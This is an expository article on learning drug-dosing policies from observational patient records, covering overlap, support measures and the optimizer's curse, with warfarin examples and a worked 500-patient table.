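# Learning drug doses from patient records when some doses were rarely tried: restricting recommendations to well-supported regions

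## Learning a dosing rule from past treatment records

Off-policy learning means learning a decision rule from data that other decision-makers produced, without trying the rule out. In medicine, those decision-makers are clinicians and the data are treatment records. A computer program for learning drug doses takes in each past patient's characteristics, dose and outcome, and returns a rule that assigns a dose to each new patient. Researchers have proposed such rules for treatments including blood thinners, cancer drugs and mechanical ventilator settings.

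### Why trials leave many doses unsettled

The usual way to compare treatments is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives what. This works well for comparing a drug with a placebo, but doses lie on a continuous scale, and each additional dose tested needs its own group of patients. *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), an international guideline adopted by the US drug regulator, the FDA, notes that large trials have typically tested a single dose because they need so many patients. Cancer researchers have traditionally raised the dose step by step in a few patients at a time until a preset share suffered severe side effects, then used the highest tolerable dose in later trials. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) advises companies to compare several dosages in randomised trials before approval,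 partly because such trials are hard to complete once a drug is on the market.

Drug combinations are harder to test because there are more regimens to compare. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations*, describe a cancer trial of two new drugs with two levels of the first, four of the second and four schedules. That makes 32 regimens, but early-phase trials usually enrol few people. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Off-Policy Learning for Dosage Combinations*, add that randomised trials of complex dosing problems are often impractical and sometimes unethical.

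Even a trial that found the best average dose would not tell a clinician which dose is best for a particular patient, because patients differ. According to FDA's 1994 guideline, one patient's response to increasing doses usually does not follow the group average, and no single dose is necessarily best for everyone.

Hospital records already include large numbers of patients on many different doses. *Development of a system to support warfarin dose decisions* used data from 19,719 inpatients at three institutions. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) argue that where treatment guidelines are unclear, recommendations based on such records should improve average outcomes over current practice, even though the effect can't be estimated correctly for every patient.

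The drawback is that clinicians had reasons for the doses they chose. The 1994 guideline gives the example of studies in which doctors raise the dose until the patient responds. The patients who respond least end up on the highest doses, so outcomes appear to get worse at the top of the range even if the higher doses aren't the cause. Simply comparing average outcomes at each dose can therefore mislead, and much of the theory is about when a better comparison is possible.

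### Warfarin: what the records contain

Warfarin is a blood thinner that researchers often use to test dosing methods. Clinicians track its effect with the international normalized ratio (INR), a standardised measure of how slowly the blood clots. Too low an INR leaves the patient at risk of clots and strokes, and too high a value can mean fatal bleeding. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes warfarin among the drugs for which a small change in dose may cause treatment failure or life-threatening harm.

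The right dose of warfarin varies widely between patients. The US label, as printed in Bryant Ranch Prepack's *WARFARIN SODIUM tablets* (2023), gives a target INR of 2.0 to 3.0 for patients with atrial fibrillation. The usual starting dose is 2 to 5 mg a day, and typical maintenance doses are 2 to 10 mg a day. The expected maintenance dose is only 0.5 to 2 mg a day for some combinations of variants in two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1, and 5 to 7 mg for others.

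*Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose* (2008) measured how much individual characteristics changed the dose in 1,015 patients. Each copy of one VKORC1 variant lowered the dose by 28%, each decade of age by 7%, and use of the heart drug amiodarone by 22%, while larger body size raised it.

The standard dataset comes from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium's *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009). The consortium built its dosing formulas on 4,043 patients and checked them on another 1,009. Of the whole population, 46.2% needed either 21 mg or less a week or 49 mg or more. The Sanger Institute's *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin Dosing?* (2009) reports that a fixed dose of 35 mg a week was never within 20% of the right dose for these patients. For them, 35 mg is either at least two-thirds too high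 or more than a quarter too low. Among the low-dose patients in the group of 1,009, a formula with genetic data came within 20% of the right dose for 49.4%, compared with 33.3% for a formula without it.

In a warfarin dataset, the characteristics are the patient's age, body size, genes and other medicines. The dose is measured in milligrams per week, and the outcome is how close the patient's INR comes to its target.

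### Potential outcomes, policies and regret

Let X denote a patient's covariates, the recorded characteristics that a dosing rule may use. Gutman and colleagues insist that these be available before the dosing decision, since a rule cannot use a laboratory result that arrives a day later. T denotes the dose the patient received, and Y denotes the outcome, scored here so that higher is better.

The potential outcome Y(t) is the outcome the patient would have if the clinician gave dose t. Each patient has one potential outcome for every possible dose, but the records contain only the one that belongs to the dose actually taken. The dose-response function averages potential outcomes over patients of the same kind:

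μ(t, x) = E[Y(t) | X = x]

Here E stands for an average, and the bar means "among patients with". The function gives the expected outcome at dose t for patients with covariates x.

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps covariates to a dose. Its value is the average outcome patients would have if clinicians followed it:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

A policy's regret is how far its value falls below that of the best possible policy, so the best policy has zero regret.

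The behaviour policy is how clinicians chose doses in the recorded data. It is a spread of doses for each kind of patient, because two clinicians may treat similar people differently. For continuous doses, statisticians describe that spread with a probability density f(t, x), called the generalized propensity score, which is higher the more often clinicians gave doses near t to patients like x.

All of this concerns choosing one dose for one patient at one moment. Machine learning calls this problem the offline contextual bandit, and *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies it under that name. Repeated dosing calls for offline reinforcement learning, because each dose alters the patient's condition and therefore the next decision. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* applied this approach to data from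 22,502 patients.

For example, suppose 500 patients are so similar that their covariates do not matter, and the standard deviation of outcomes between patients is 20 points.

| Daily dose | Patients | Observed mean outcome | True mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 100 | 51 | 50 |
| 4 mg | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 mg | 150 | 63 | 64 |
| 8 mg | 8 | 66 | 58 |
| 10 mg | 2 | 70 | 50 |

The last column shows the average that each dose would produce in an unlimited number of such patients. No real dataset reveals these true means. The policy "give everyone 4 mg" has a true value of 60. The best policy gives everyone 6 mg and has a value of 64, so the regret of the 4 mg policy is 4 points. The behaviour policy gave 2 mg to 20% of patients, 4 mg to 48%, 6 mg to 30%, 8 mg to 1.6% and 10 mg to 0.4%. Its value is the average of the true means weighted by those shares, which is about 59.

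### When records can answer the question

Potential outcomes are hypothetical, and records contain only what happened. Researchers connect the two with three assumptions.

- **Consistency:** the outcome on record is the patient's potential outcome under the dose that the patient received.
- **No hidden confounding:** the covariates include every factor that influenced both the dose and the outcome.
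- **Overlap:** every dose under consideration had a real chance of going to every kind of patient.

Together they allow a short derivation:

E[Y(t) | X = x] = E[Y(t) | T = t, X = x] = E[Y | T = t, X = x]

The first step assumes no hidden confounding. If the covariates account for everything that influenced both dose and outcome, then patients of kind x who received dose t are a fair sample of all patients of kind x. Consistency justifies the second step, which replaces their potential outcomes with their recorded ones. Overlap guarantees that there are such patients to average over. The right-hand side contains only recorded quantities, so an analyst can estimate it. Gutman and colleagues stress that no test on the data can confirm the assumption about confounding, so an analyst has to defend it from knowledge of how clinicians chose doses.

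### Two ways to estimate a policy's value

One way is to model the outcomes. The analyst fits a dose-response function μ̂ to the records, uses it to predict how each of the n patients would do on the dose the policy recommends, and averages the predictions:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ μ̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ)

This is the plug-in estimator, or direct method. In the 500-patient example, the simplest fitted function is the column of observed means, and the estimate for "give everyone 4 mg" is 60. With real covariates, the analyst needs a regression or a neural network, and the estimate is only as accurate as that model. Kallus and Zhou (2018) warn in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments* that a model fitted to one pattern of treatment can predict outcomes poorly under a different pattern.

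The analyst can instead reweight the patients without modelling outcomes. This method keeps only the patients who received the dose the policy recommends and divides each one's outcome by their chance of getting that dose. Suppose clinicians gave 4 mg to one in ten patients over 80 and to half of the younger ones. Each older patient on 4 mg then counts as ten people and each younger one as two, which restores the age mix of the whole population. In the 500-patient example, 240 patients received 4 mg, so the chance was 0.48. Their outcomes add up to 14,400, and dividing by 0.48 and then by 500 gives 60 again. The two methods agree here because the patients are all alike, but they can disagree when covariates matter and either the outcome model or the estimated chances are wrong.

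Inverse weighting breaks down when the dose is truly continuous. If a policy recommends 5.13 mg, probably nobody in the records received exactly that amount, and the analyst would have to throw away every patient. Kallus and Zhou solved this by letting nearby doses count:

V̂(π) = (1/(nh)) Σᵢ K((π(xᵢ) − tᵢ)/h) · yᵢ / f(tᵢ, xᵢ)

K is a kernel, a function that is largest when the recommended and received doses are equal and decreases as they move apart. The bandwidth h controls how quickly it decreases. Kallus and Zhou also give a version that divides by the sum of the weights, which can make the estimate more stable. In the example, for a policy of giving everyone 5 mg and a kernel that extends 2 mg to either side, the estimate uses the patients who took 4 mg and 6 mg. Both groups are 1 mg away and count equally after reweighting, so the estimate is halfway between 60 and 63, or 61.5.

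The choice of bandwidth h trades bias against variance. A wide kernel averages over doses that have different effects, and Kallus and Zhou prove that the resulting bias grows with the square of h and with how sharply the dose-response curve bends. With a narrow kernel, the estimate depends on few patients, so its variance is higher. The variance is roughly proportional to 1/(nh), and it also rises where f is small because clinicians seldom gave the recommended dose. The best bandwidth is proportional to n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many patients.

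A cruder method sorts doses into bins and handles each bin as a separate treatment. In simulations with up to 300 patients, Kallus and Zhou found that using ten equal bins gave biased estimates with a larger variance than the kernel estimates.

Analysts can also combine the two approaches. A doubly robust estimator begins with the plug-in prediction and corrects it with the reweighted errors that the outcome model makes on nearby patients:

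V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ μ̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) + K((π(xᵢ) − tᵢ)/h) · (yᵢ − μ̂(tᵢ, xᵢ)) / (h · f(tᵢ, xᵢ)) ]

The correction averages to zero if the outcome model is right. If the model is wrong but the propensity score is right, the correction removes the model's bias, apart from the bias that kernel smoothing introduces.

To learn a policy, the analyst searches a family of candidate rules for the one with the best estimated value. Kallus and Zhou did this for warfarin, using rules that compute the dose as a weighted sum of covariates. Records don't show how a patient would have done on a dose they never took, so Kallus and Zhou took each patient's final stable dose as the correct one. They defined the loss as how far a recommendation fell outside a band of 10% on either side of that dose. For a patient who needs 35 mg a week, the band ends at 38.5 mg, so a recommendation of 42 mg has a loss of 3.5.

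The rule Kallus and Zhou learned with the kernel estimator had a mean loss of 10.19, compared with 11.02 for a rule learned with the plug-in method and 11.67 for giving everyone the average dose. The best rule of this form, which they could find only by looking at the correct doses, had a mean loss of 8.93, so the kernel method closed a bit over half of the gap between the average dose and the best rule. The test was easier than learning from real records, because they simulated the training doses, made half of the variation in those doses random, and could use the exact propensity score. Real clinicians don't choose doses with that much randomness, and their records don't include the probability of each dose.

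## What overlap and data support mean, and how they are measured

Reweighted estimates become unreliable where clinicians seldom gave a dose. The overlap assumption excludes such cases and has a weak and a strict form.

### Weak and strict overlap

Weak overlap requires the density f(t, x) to be above zero for every dose t under consideration and every kind of patient x. Strict overlap requires f(t, x) ≥ ε for all of them, for some constant ε > 0. When there are only two treatments, the density becomes an ordinary probability, the propensity score e(x), and strict overlap means η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for some constant η > 0. With η = 0.1, every kind of patient has at least a 10% chance of each treatment.

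Weak overlap would be enough in an unlimited dataset, which would contain patients of every kind on every dose, but it may not be enough in a real one. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain that the lowest variance a broad class of standard estimators can reach depends on 1/e(x) and 1/(1 − e(x)), which have no upper limit unless overlap is strict. In the 500-patient example, clinicians gave 10 mg to only two patients (0.4%), so reweighting counts each of them as 250 people.

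*Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) uses simulated data to measure how poor overlap affects estimates. As the share of patients with a propensity score outside 0.05 to 0.95 rose from 1.8% to 29.9%, the largest weight on a single patient rose from about 15 to 105 on average. The typical error of a doubly robust estimator rose from 0.12 to 0.46, while that of residual-on-residual regression rose only from 0.10 to 0.14. Residual-on-residual regression relates the part of the outcome that covariates don't predict to the part of the treatment they don't predict, so patients whose treatment was almost certain have little influence on the estimate. If the effect differs between patients, the estimate mainly describes those who could have received either treatment.

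Treating every dose or combination as a separate option makes the problem worse. Even if clinicians spread n patients evenly across k options, each option has only about n/k patients. A dataset of 500 patients would have about 16 for each of the 32 regimens in the cancer trial that Chen and colleagues describe. In *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments*, Kramer, Kennedy and Opper (2026) prove that without further assumptions the mean squared error cannot shrink faster than k/n. A continuous dose avoids this dependence on k because its density can stay above a fixed minimum however finely the dose varies, but the estimate then depends on neighbouring doses having similar effects.

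### Doses never given and doses missing by chance

If nobody in a group received a certain dose, that dose may be impossible for the group, or it may be possible but absent from the sample by chance. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, illustrate this with a table of 246 people with two treatment options, grouped by two yes/no characteristics. All 15 people in one of the four groups received the treatment. The rules may never allow such people to go untreated, or 1% of them may go untreated, in which case a sample of 15 would include no untreated people 86% of the time. The table fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

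The cause determines what an analyst can do about the gap. More records from the same source will eventually fill it if the option was only rare, at least when the covariates have few possible values, but never if the option was impossible. When the option was only rare, a statistical model can also fill the gap using data from similar groups, but the result then depends on the model. In Zivich and colleagues' table, a logistic regression that treats the two characteristics as acting separately gives the 15 people a non-zero chance of going untreated. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives a similar estimate if each final branch must hold at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it can estimate the chance as zero, and reweighting then divides by zero.

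Truly impossible doses may be uncommon. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, argue that even when a drug is illegal or unsafe for a patient, somebody might break the rule. Their own data, from children taking the HIV drug efavirenz, come close to an exception. They asked what would happen if every child had a blood level of 1 mg/L twelve hours after a dose, but children who break the drug down slowly could not get that low on the recommended doses. The dataset also had a gap due to small numbers, since only three of the 58 children had failed to take their medicine as prescribed.

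A propensity model can also show a gap in overlap that isn't real. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, warns that a model that fits its sample too closely can produce extreme scores even when the real chances of treatment are moderate.

### Why recording more about patients makes overlap worse

D'Amour and colleagues proved that strict overlap becomes a much stronger assumption as the number of covariates grows. Their theorem compares a treated group with an untreated one. Suppose that half of all patients receive the treatment, and that within each group the p covariates are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. Let m₁ₖ and m₀ₖ be the average of covariate k in the treated and untreated groups. Strict overlap then implies

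(1/p) Σₖ |m₁ₖ − m₀ₖ| ≤ √[(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / p]

For η = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 2.67/√p. With 10 covariates, the two groups can differ by up to 0.84 standard deviations on the average covariate. With 100 covariates the limit is 0.27, and with 1,000 it is 0.08.

This is because every covariate on which the groups differ helps predict who received the treatment. Enough of these covariates together make a patient's treatment nearly certain, so the probability of the alternative falls below the floor. The limit need not shrink when the covariates are highly correlated, because a tenth measure of how ill someone is adds little information to the first nine.

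The theorem concerns two treatments, but it also applies to doses. Suppose the density is at least 0.02 per mg between 0 and 10 mg. Every patient then has at least a 10% chance (0.02 × 5) of a dose above 5 mg and at least a 10% chance of one below it. If there are many uncorrelated covariates, patients on high and low doses must therefore be nearly alike on average. Clinicians who adjust the dose to age, body size, kidney function and other medicines make these two groups differ.

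Analysts record more covariates to make hidden confounding less likely, but those covariates also make the dose easier to predict, which reduces overlap. An analyst with a rich dataset may have dealt with most of the confounding but have hardly any comparable patients left.

Analysts often handle poor overlap by trimming, or discarding patients whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues show that this can remove most of the patients. If a model can predict the treatment correctly for a share A of patients, then at most a share (1 − A)/η of all patients have a probability of at least η of receiving each treatment. With 98% accuracy and η = 0.1, trimming leaves at most a fifth of the patients.

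Strict overlap still holds on all the recorded covariates if clinicians' choices depended on only a few of them and it holds on those few, but those few must then also account for all the confounding. D'Amour and colleagues also recommend methods that remove information about treatment choice from the covariates without reintroducing confounding. The usual example is to leave out a covariate that affects the outcome only through the treatment. Identifying such covariates again requires outside knowledge.

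### A common dose for a rare patient

The generalized propensity score f(t, x) measures conditional support, the density of dose t given patient characteristics x. Joint support, the amount of data near both x and t, also depends on how common such patients are. The joint density p(x) × f(t, x) measures it, where p(x) is the density of patients with characteristics x.

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients. One group of 4,000 received doses spread evenly from 0 to 10 mg. Another group has only four patients, who share a rare combination of genes. A model fits a normal curve to their doses, with a mean of 2 mg and a standard deviation of 0.5 mg.

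| At a dose of 2 mg | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on record | 4,000 | 4 |
| Conditional density, per mg | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Share of all patients × conditional density | 0.04 | 0.0003 |
| Expected patients within 0.5 mg | 400 | about 3 |

Conditional density gives 2 mg eight times as much support in the rare group, even though that support depends on about three people. The density estimate is also doubtful, because a model can't learn the shape of a curve from four patients without relying heavily on data from others. Schweisthal and colleagues constrain their dosing policies by conditional density alone, so their rule could allow a dose like this one.

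Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, found the same weakness in methods for repeated decisions. Several existing algorithms checked how probable an action was in the current situation, but not how often that situation appeared in the data. In one small simulated problem, existing algorithms at first found the best policy less often as the dataset grew, because a few examples of rare events appeared and the algorithms relied on them. Performance recovered only once the dataset was large enough to cover the rare events. Liu and colleagues instead allowed an action only where the estimated joint density of situation and action reached a threshold.

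### Why one density cut-off does not suit every patient

A density is a probability per milligram and has no upper limit, whereas a probability has no units and can't exceed 1. A normal curve peaks at about 0.8 per mg if its standard deviation is 0.5 mg, and at about 8 per mg if it is 0.05 mg. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, trace the difficulty to the fact that the area under every density curve is 1. The curve therefore has to be lower when clinicians vary the dose more widely.

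Suppose an analyst allows only doses with a conditional density of at least 0.15 per mg. In the rare group, this rule permits any dose within about 0.9 mg of 2 mg. In the common group, the density is 0.1 at every dose, so the rule forbids all of them, even though 4,000 patients cover the whole range. The rule therefore excludes the group in which clinicians varied the dose most, where the records are most informative about the dose's effects. A cut-off of 0.05 would allow the common group's doses, but it would still forbid every dose in a group with doses spread evenly from 0 to 30 mg, where the density would be 0.03.

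Changing the units changes the result too. If the analyst records doses in milligrams per week, both densities fall to a seventh of their former values, and a cut-off of 0.15 forbids every dose in both groups. Dividing the cut-off by seven repairs that. Switching to the logarithm of the dose, which is common for drugs, is harder to repair because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others:

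density on the log scale = t × density on the milligram scale

For the common group, the density on the natural-log scale is 0.1 at 1 mg and 1.0 at 10 mg. A dose of 10 mg now appears to have ten times as much support as 1 mg, although the patients and their doses have not changed.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) examines this problem in programs that use density to flag unusual data. Even when the density model is perfect, rescaling the data can make the density equal everywhere or reverse which points look unusual. A better neural network therefore can't solve the problem. The analyst has to choose a dose scale for clinical reasons, such as a log scale if doubling the dose matters about as much at the bottom of the range as at the top.

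Schweisthal and colleagues estimate density with a conditional normalizing flow, a type of neural network, and set their cut-off at the 5% quantile of the densities in the training data. This cut-off adjusts when the units change from days to weeks, but it is still the same for every patient.

Bao and Schomaker give each patient a separate cut-off by defining a highest-density region, the set of the patient's most likely doses that together hold a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. In the rare group, this region runs from about 1 to 3 mg. They then calculate a non-overlap ratio for each dose, which is the proportion of patients whose region excludes it. In an analysis of efavirenz blood levels in 83 children, the ratio was close to zero between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L and rose on both sides of that range.

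This improves on a single cut-off, but it has gaps. Bao and Schomaker acknowledge that the region means little when doses are evenly spread. In the common group, for example, any set of doses that covers 9.5 of the 10 mg qualifies. If dose were measured on a log scale, the region would leave out everything below 0.5 mg. The method also excludes 5% of the probability however much data there is. In the common group, about 200 patients received the excluded doses, while the region for the rare group still looks well supported even though it is based on only four patients.

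### How analysts measure support

The simplest way to measure support is to sort patients into groups and doses into bins, then require a minimum number of records in each cell, meaning each combination of group and bin. This count is easy to explain to a clinician and measures joint support directly, but it works only for a few covariates, since ten yes/no characteristics and five dose bins already make 5,120 cells. Broader groups put more patients in each cell, but they can combine patients who could never have received a dose with others who often did.

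Simple boundaries have a similar problem. If young patients received low doses and old patients high ones, a box drawn around all the recorded ages and doses includes high doses for young patients, even though no young patient received them. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) shows this with a standard dataset of iris flowers, where one box method returned a region with a large empty space.

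Density models handle more covariates, but they have the unit problem and the model can be wrong. Ring and Schomaker add that estimating a density introduces uncertainty that counting patients does not. The model is also difficult to check. When there are two treatments, analysts commonly plot the propensity scores of both groups and check whether the curves overlap. *Three Routes to One Answer* calls a good plot reassuring but inconclusive, because a single score cannot show that every region of the covariates contains both groups.

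Ring and Schomaker prefer to measure support by counting the records near a given patient and proposed dose. Every record gets a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with its distance from that patient and dose, and the sum of the weights is the number of effective data points. The analyst sets how quickly the weights fall by choosing the distance at which a record counts as half a patient. As a rule of thumb, they use one standard deviation for each covariate and half a standard deviation for the treatment.

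In the 500-patient example, doses have a standard deviation of about 1.5 mg, so a record 0.76 mg away counts as half a data point. A dose of 10 mg then has about 2.1 effective data points. If the analyst believes that the dose-response curve is smooth and sets the half-weight distance to 2 mg instead, the total rises to about 16. The data can't determine which distance is right. About 14 of those 16 points come from patients on lower doses, and nobody took more than 10 mg. Ring and Schomaker acknowledge that the measure gives neighbours on one side of a dose as much weight as the same number on both sides, although one-sided neighbours give much less information about which way the curve bends.

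Distance also becomes less useful as the number of covariates grows. If each difference of one standard deviation halves a record's weight, a record that differs from the patient by that much on ten covariates gets about a thousandth of the full weight. Ring and Schomaker describe a neighbour who matches on 99 of 100 variables and differs only in gender, but whom the method might ignore entirely. They suggest limiting how much any one variable can reduce the weight, which requires deciding in advance how much each difference matters.

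On the efavirenz data, the method identified poorly supported patients whom an average would not have revealed. At a blood level of 1 mg/L, four of the 58 children had fewer than 1.4 effective data points, and three of them were the children who had not taken their medicine as prescribed. When Ring and Schomaker stopped counting data from children with different metabolisms as support for one another, many more children had almost no support, mostly those who broke the drug down slowly.

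A different approach is to fit many models and see where their predictions differ. In *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) did this for two treatments by randomly switching off parts of a neural network, which gives a slightly different prediction each time. The predictions vary more where there is less data, whether because the treatment is rare or because the kind of patient is rare, so the measure responds to joint support. They also point out that a propensity cut-off ignores how many similar patients there are. On two standard benchmarks, withholding recommendations from the patients whose predictions varied most gave better results than withholding them by propensity score.

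Models can also agree and be wrong, especially if they share an assumption. A straight line fitted to the 500 patients predicts an outcome of about 75 points at 10 mg, a dose that only two patients took and whose true mean is 50. Lines fitted to fresh samples of the same size and dose mix would typically differ from one another by only a few points at that dose, because the hundreds of patients on lower doses largely determine the fit.

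## The argument for keeping recommendations within the data

The case for restricting a dosing policy to well-supported doses has four premises:

1. Estimates are less accurate for doses that few patients received.
2. The dose with the highest estimate tends to do worse than its estimate.
3. An analyst can recognise poorly supported doses before recommending any.
4. A good dose remains once the analyst has excluded the poorly supported ones.

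If all of these claims are true, the analyst should recommend the dose with the highest estimate among those with enough data. The first two follow largely from statistics, but the last depends on why clinicians seldom gave a dose, and the records usually don't contain the reason.

### Why thin data make estimates less accurate

The standard error of a group's mean outcome is the typical size of the random error in that mean. It equals the standard deviation of patients' outcomes divided by the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. In the 500-patient example, the standard deviation is 20 points.

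| Daily dose | Patients | Observed mean | Standard error | Observed minus true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 100 | 51 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 4 mg | 240 | 60 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 6 mg | 150 | 63 | 1.6 | −1 |
| 8 mg | 8 | 66 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 10 mg | 2 | 70 | 14.1 | 20 |

The 20-point error in the mean at 10 mg is only 1.4 standard errors, so chance alone would produce an overestimate at least that large in about one dataset in 13.

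Most dosing models also learn from neighbouring doses and similar patients, so the number of patients who received a dose doesn't determine the models' accuracy at that dose. In *Sources of Gain*, Bockel-Rickermann, Vanderschueren and colleagues (2024) tested whether thin data still matter for such models. Using benchmark datasets with simulated doses and outcomes, they spread doses first evenly, then unevenly but at random, and finally according to each patient's characteristics. On a standard dosing benchmark, the errors came from the uneven spread and were largest in the dose ranges with few patients. Linking doses to patient characteristics was not an important source of error in any of the four datasets. The simulations had no hidden confounding, so they can't show how much harm it would do.

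Plenty of data does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be restated in milligrams. Suppose the outcome rises steadily from 0 with no drug to 100 at 9.9 mg, then plunges to 0 at 10 mg, and unlimited records cover all doses evenly. A straight line through zero fits with a typical error of about 6 points. But because a straight line cannot follow the drop, it is highest at 10 mg, where it predicts 99.5 and the true outcome is 0. Requiring a minimum number of patients at each dose would not prevent a recommendation of 10 mg, which has as much data as the other doses.

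### Why the highest estimate tends to disappoint

Suppose three doses have the same true mean, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is probably too high. All three estimates fall below the true mean in only one dataset in eight, so the highest is an overestimate in the other seven.

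The highest of n estimates is below a value v only if all n are. If each estimate has probability F(v) of being below v, the highest has probability F(v)ⁿ. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 standard errors above the true mean for three doses, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. For the 32 regimens in the cancer trial that Chen and colleagues describe, it would be about 2.07 standard errors above.

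The result doesn't require equal true means or normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let t̂ be the dose with the highest estimate and t* the dose that is truly best. Then

μ̂(t̂) − μ(t̂) ≥ μ̂(t̂) − μ(t*) ≥ μ̂(t*) − μ(t*)

The first inequality holds because no dose has a higher true mean than t*, and the second because no dose has a higher estimate than t̂. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages to zero over many datasets. The left-hand side is the disappointment from following the highest estimate, so its average cannot be negative.

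*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect, but the idea is older. Thaler (1988) credits three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield with first describing the related "winner's curse" in 1971. The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize most. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, traces the version without rival bidders to finance papers by Brown in 1974 and Smidt in 1979. Brown and Smidt observed that estimates for the projects a company adopts look too optimistic because the company rejects those with low estimates.

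The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. When the true values are two standard errors apart, the figures are 0.21 standard errors and 92%. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which originally gave 0.22 and 0.05. Errors that the options share also reduce the effect, since an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which is highest.

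The main complication in dosing records is that standard errors differ so much between doses. A dose with few patients can rank first by luck far more easily than a common one. Bertsimas and McCord (2018), in *Optimization over Continuous and Multi-dimensional Decisions with Observational Data*, warn that choosing the best prediction can therefore select an option whose outcome is very uncertain. In the 500-patient example, 10 mg has the highest observed mean, but only two patients took it. An analyst who recommends it expects 70 and gets 50, which is 14 points worse than 6 mg would have given. This result is not unusual, since 8 or 10 mg would have the highest mean in about a third of datasets with the same group sizes and normally distributed errors.

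Choosing a dose on half of the records and estimating its value on the other half removes this bias from the estimate if the only errors are random. Splitting the records doesn't improve the choice itself, and each half might have just one patient on 10 mg. Bastani and colleagues prove that splitting doesn't fix even the estimate when the model is biased. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment, and a published method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that learned policies from data, 53 used a model's predictions to judge the policy. Of those 53, 35 used the same model that had chosen the policy, and 16 were about healthcare.

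Clinical trials that drop weaker treatments partway through have a similar problem. In *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2023) explain that the bias is generally larger when researchers select treatments early, with little data.

### Whether an analyst can recognise thin regions in advance

Data support depends on doses and covariates, but not on outcomes. An analyst can therefore decide which doses to exclude before seeing patients' outcomes, so lucky outcomes cannot influence the decision. In the 500-patient example, making this decision only requires counting patients and setting a minimum.

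| Minimum patients per dose | Dose chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 10 mg | 14 |
| 3 to 8 | 8 mg | 6 |
| 9 to 150 | 6 mg | 0 |
| 151 to 240 | 4 mg | 4 |

Any minimum from 9 to 150, including 30, selects 6 mg, the true best dose. But the analyst can't see the last column, and one who tried several minimums and kept the one with the highest estimated value would end up at 10 mg again. It is safer to choose the minimum based on the accuracy needed. Requiring 30 patients keeps every standard error below about 3.7 points.

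*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) uses a minimum count for children on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. Options below the minimum keep the probability with which clinicians chose them in the past. The remaining probability goes to the supported option with the highest estimate. If no option has enough data, the policy is usual care. With a minimum of 30, applying this rule to the 500 patients would leave 1.6% of patients on 8 mg and 0.4% on 10 mg and give everyone else 6 mg. Its true value would be 63.8, compared with about 59 for the clinicians' mix of doses.

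With many covariates, the analyst has to replace a count of patients with a density or distance measure, which is least certain in the sparse regions it is supposed to identify. Analysts can usually recognise a dose that almost nobody received, but whether a borderline dose counts as well supported depends on the measure and the cut-off.

### Whether a good dose remains

The restriction worked in the example because the best dose was also a common one. If the true mean at 8 mg were 72 instead, and nothing else changed, the restricted analyst would still choose 6 mg but would lose 8 points compared with the best dose.

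The analyst could not have told from the records whether the true mean at 8 mg was 58 or 72. The observed mean is 66, with a standard error of 7.1, so it is 1.1 standard errors above 58 and 0.8 below 72, and either value is plausible. With 30 patients on 8 mg, the two values would be almost four standard errors apart, and the analyst could usually distinguish them.

The averages over many datasets with these group sizes show what is at stake:

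| True mean at 8 mg | Average regret without restriction | Average regret with a minimum of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 72 | 2.5 | 8.1 |

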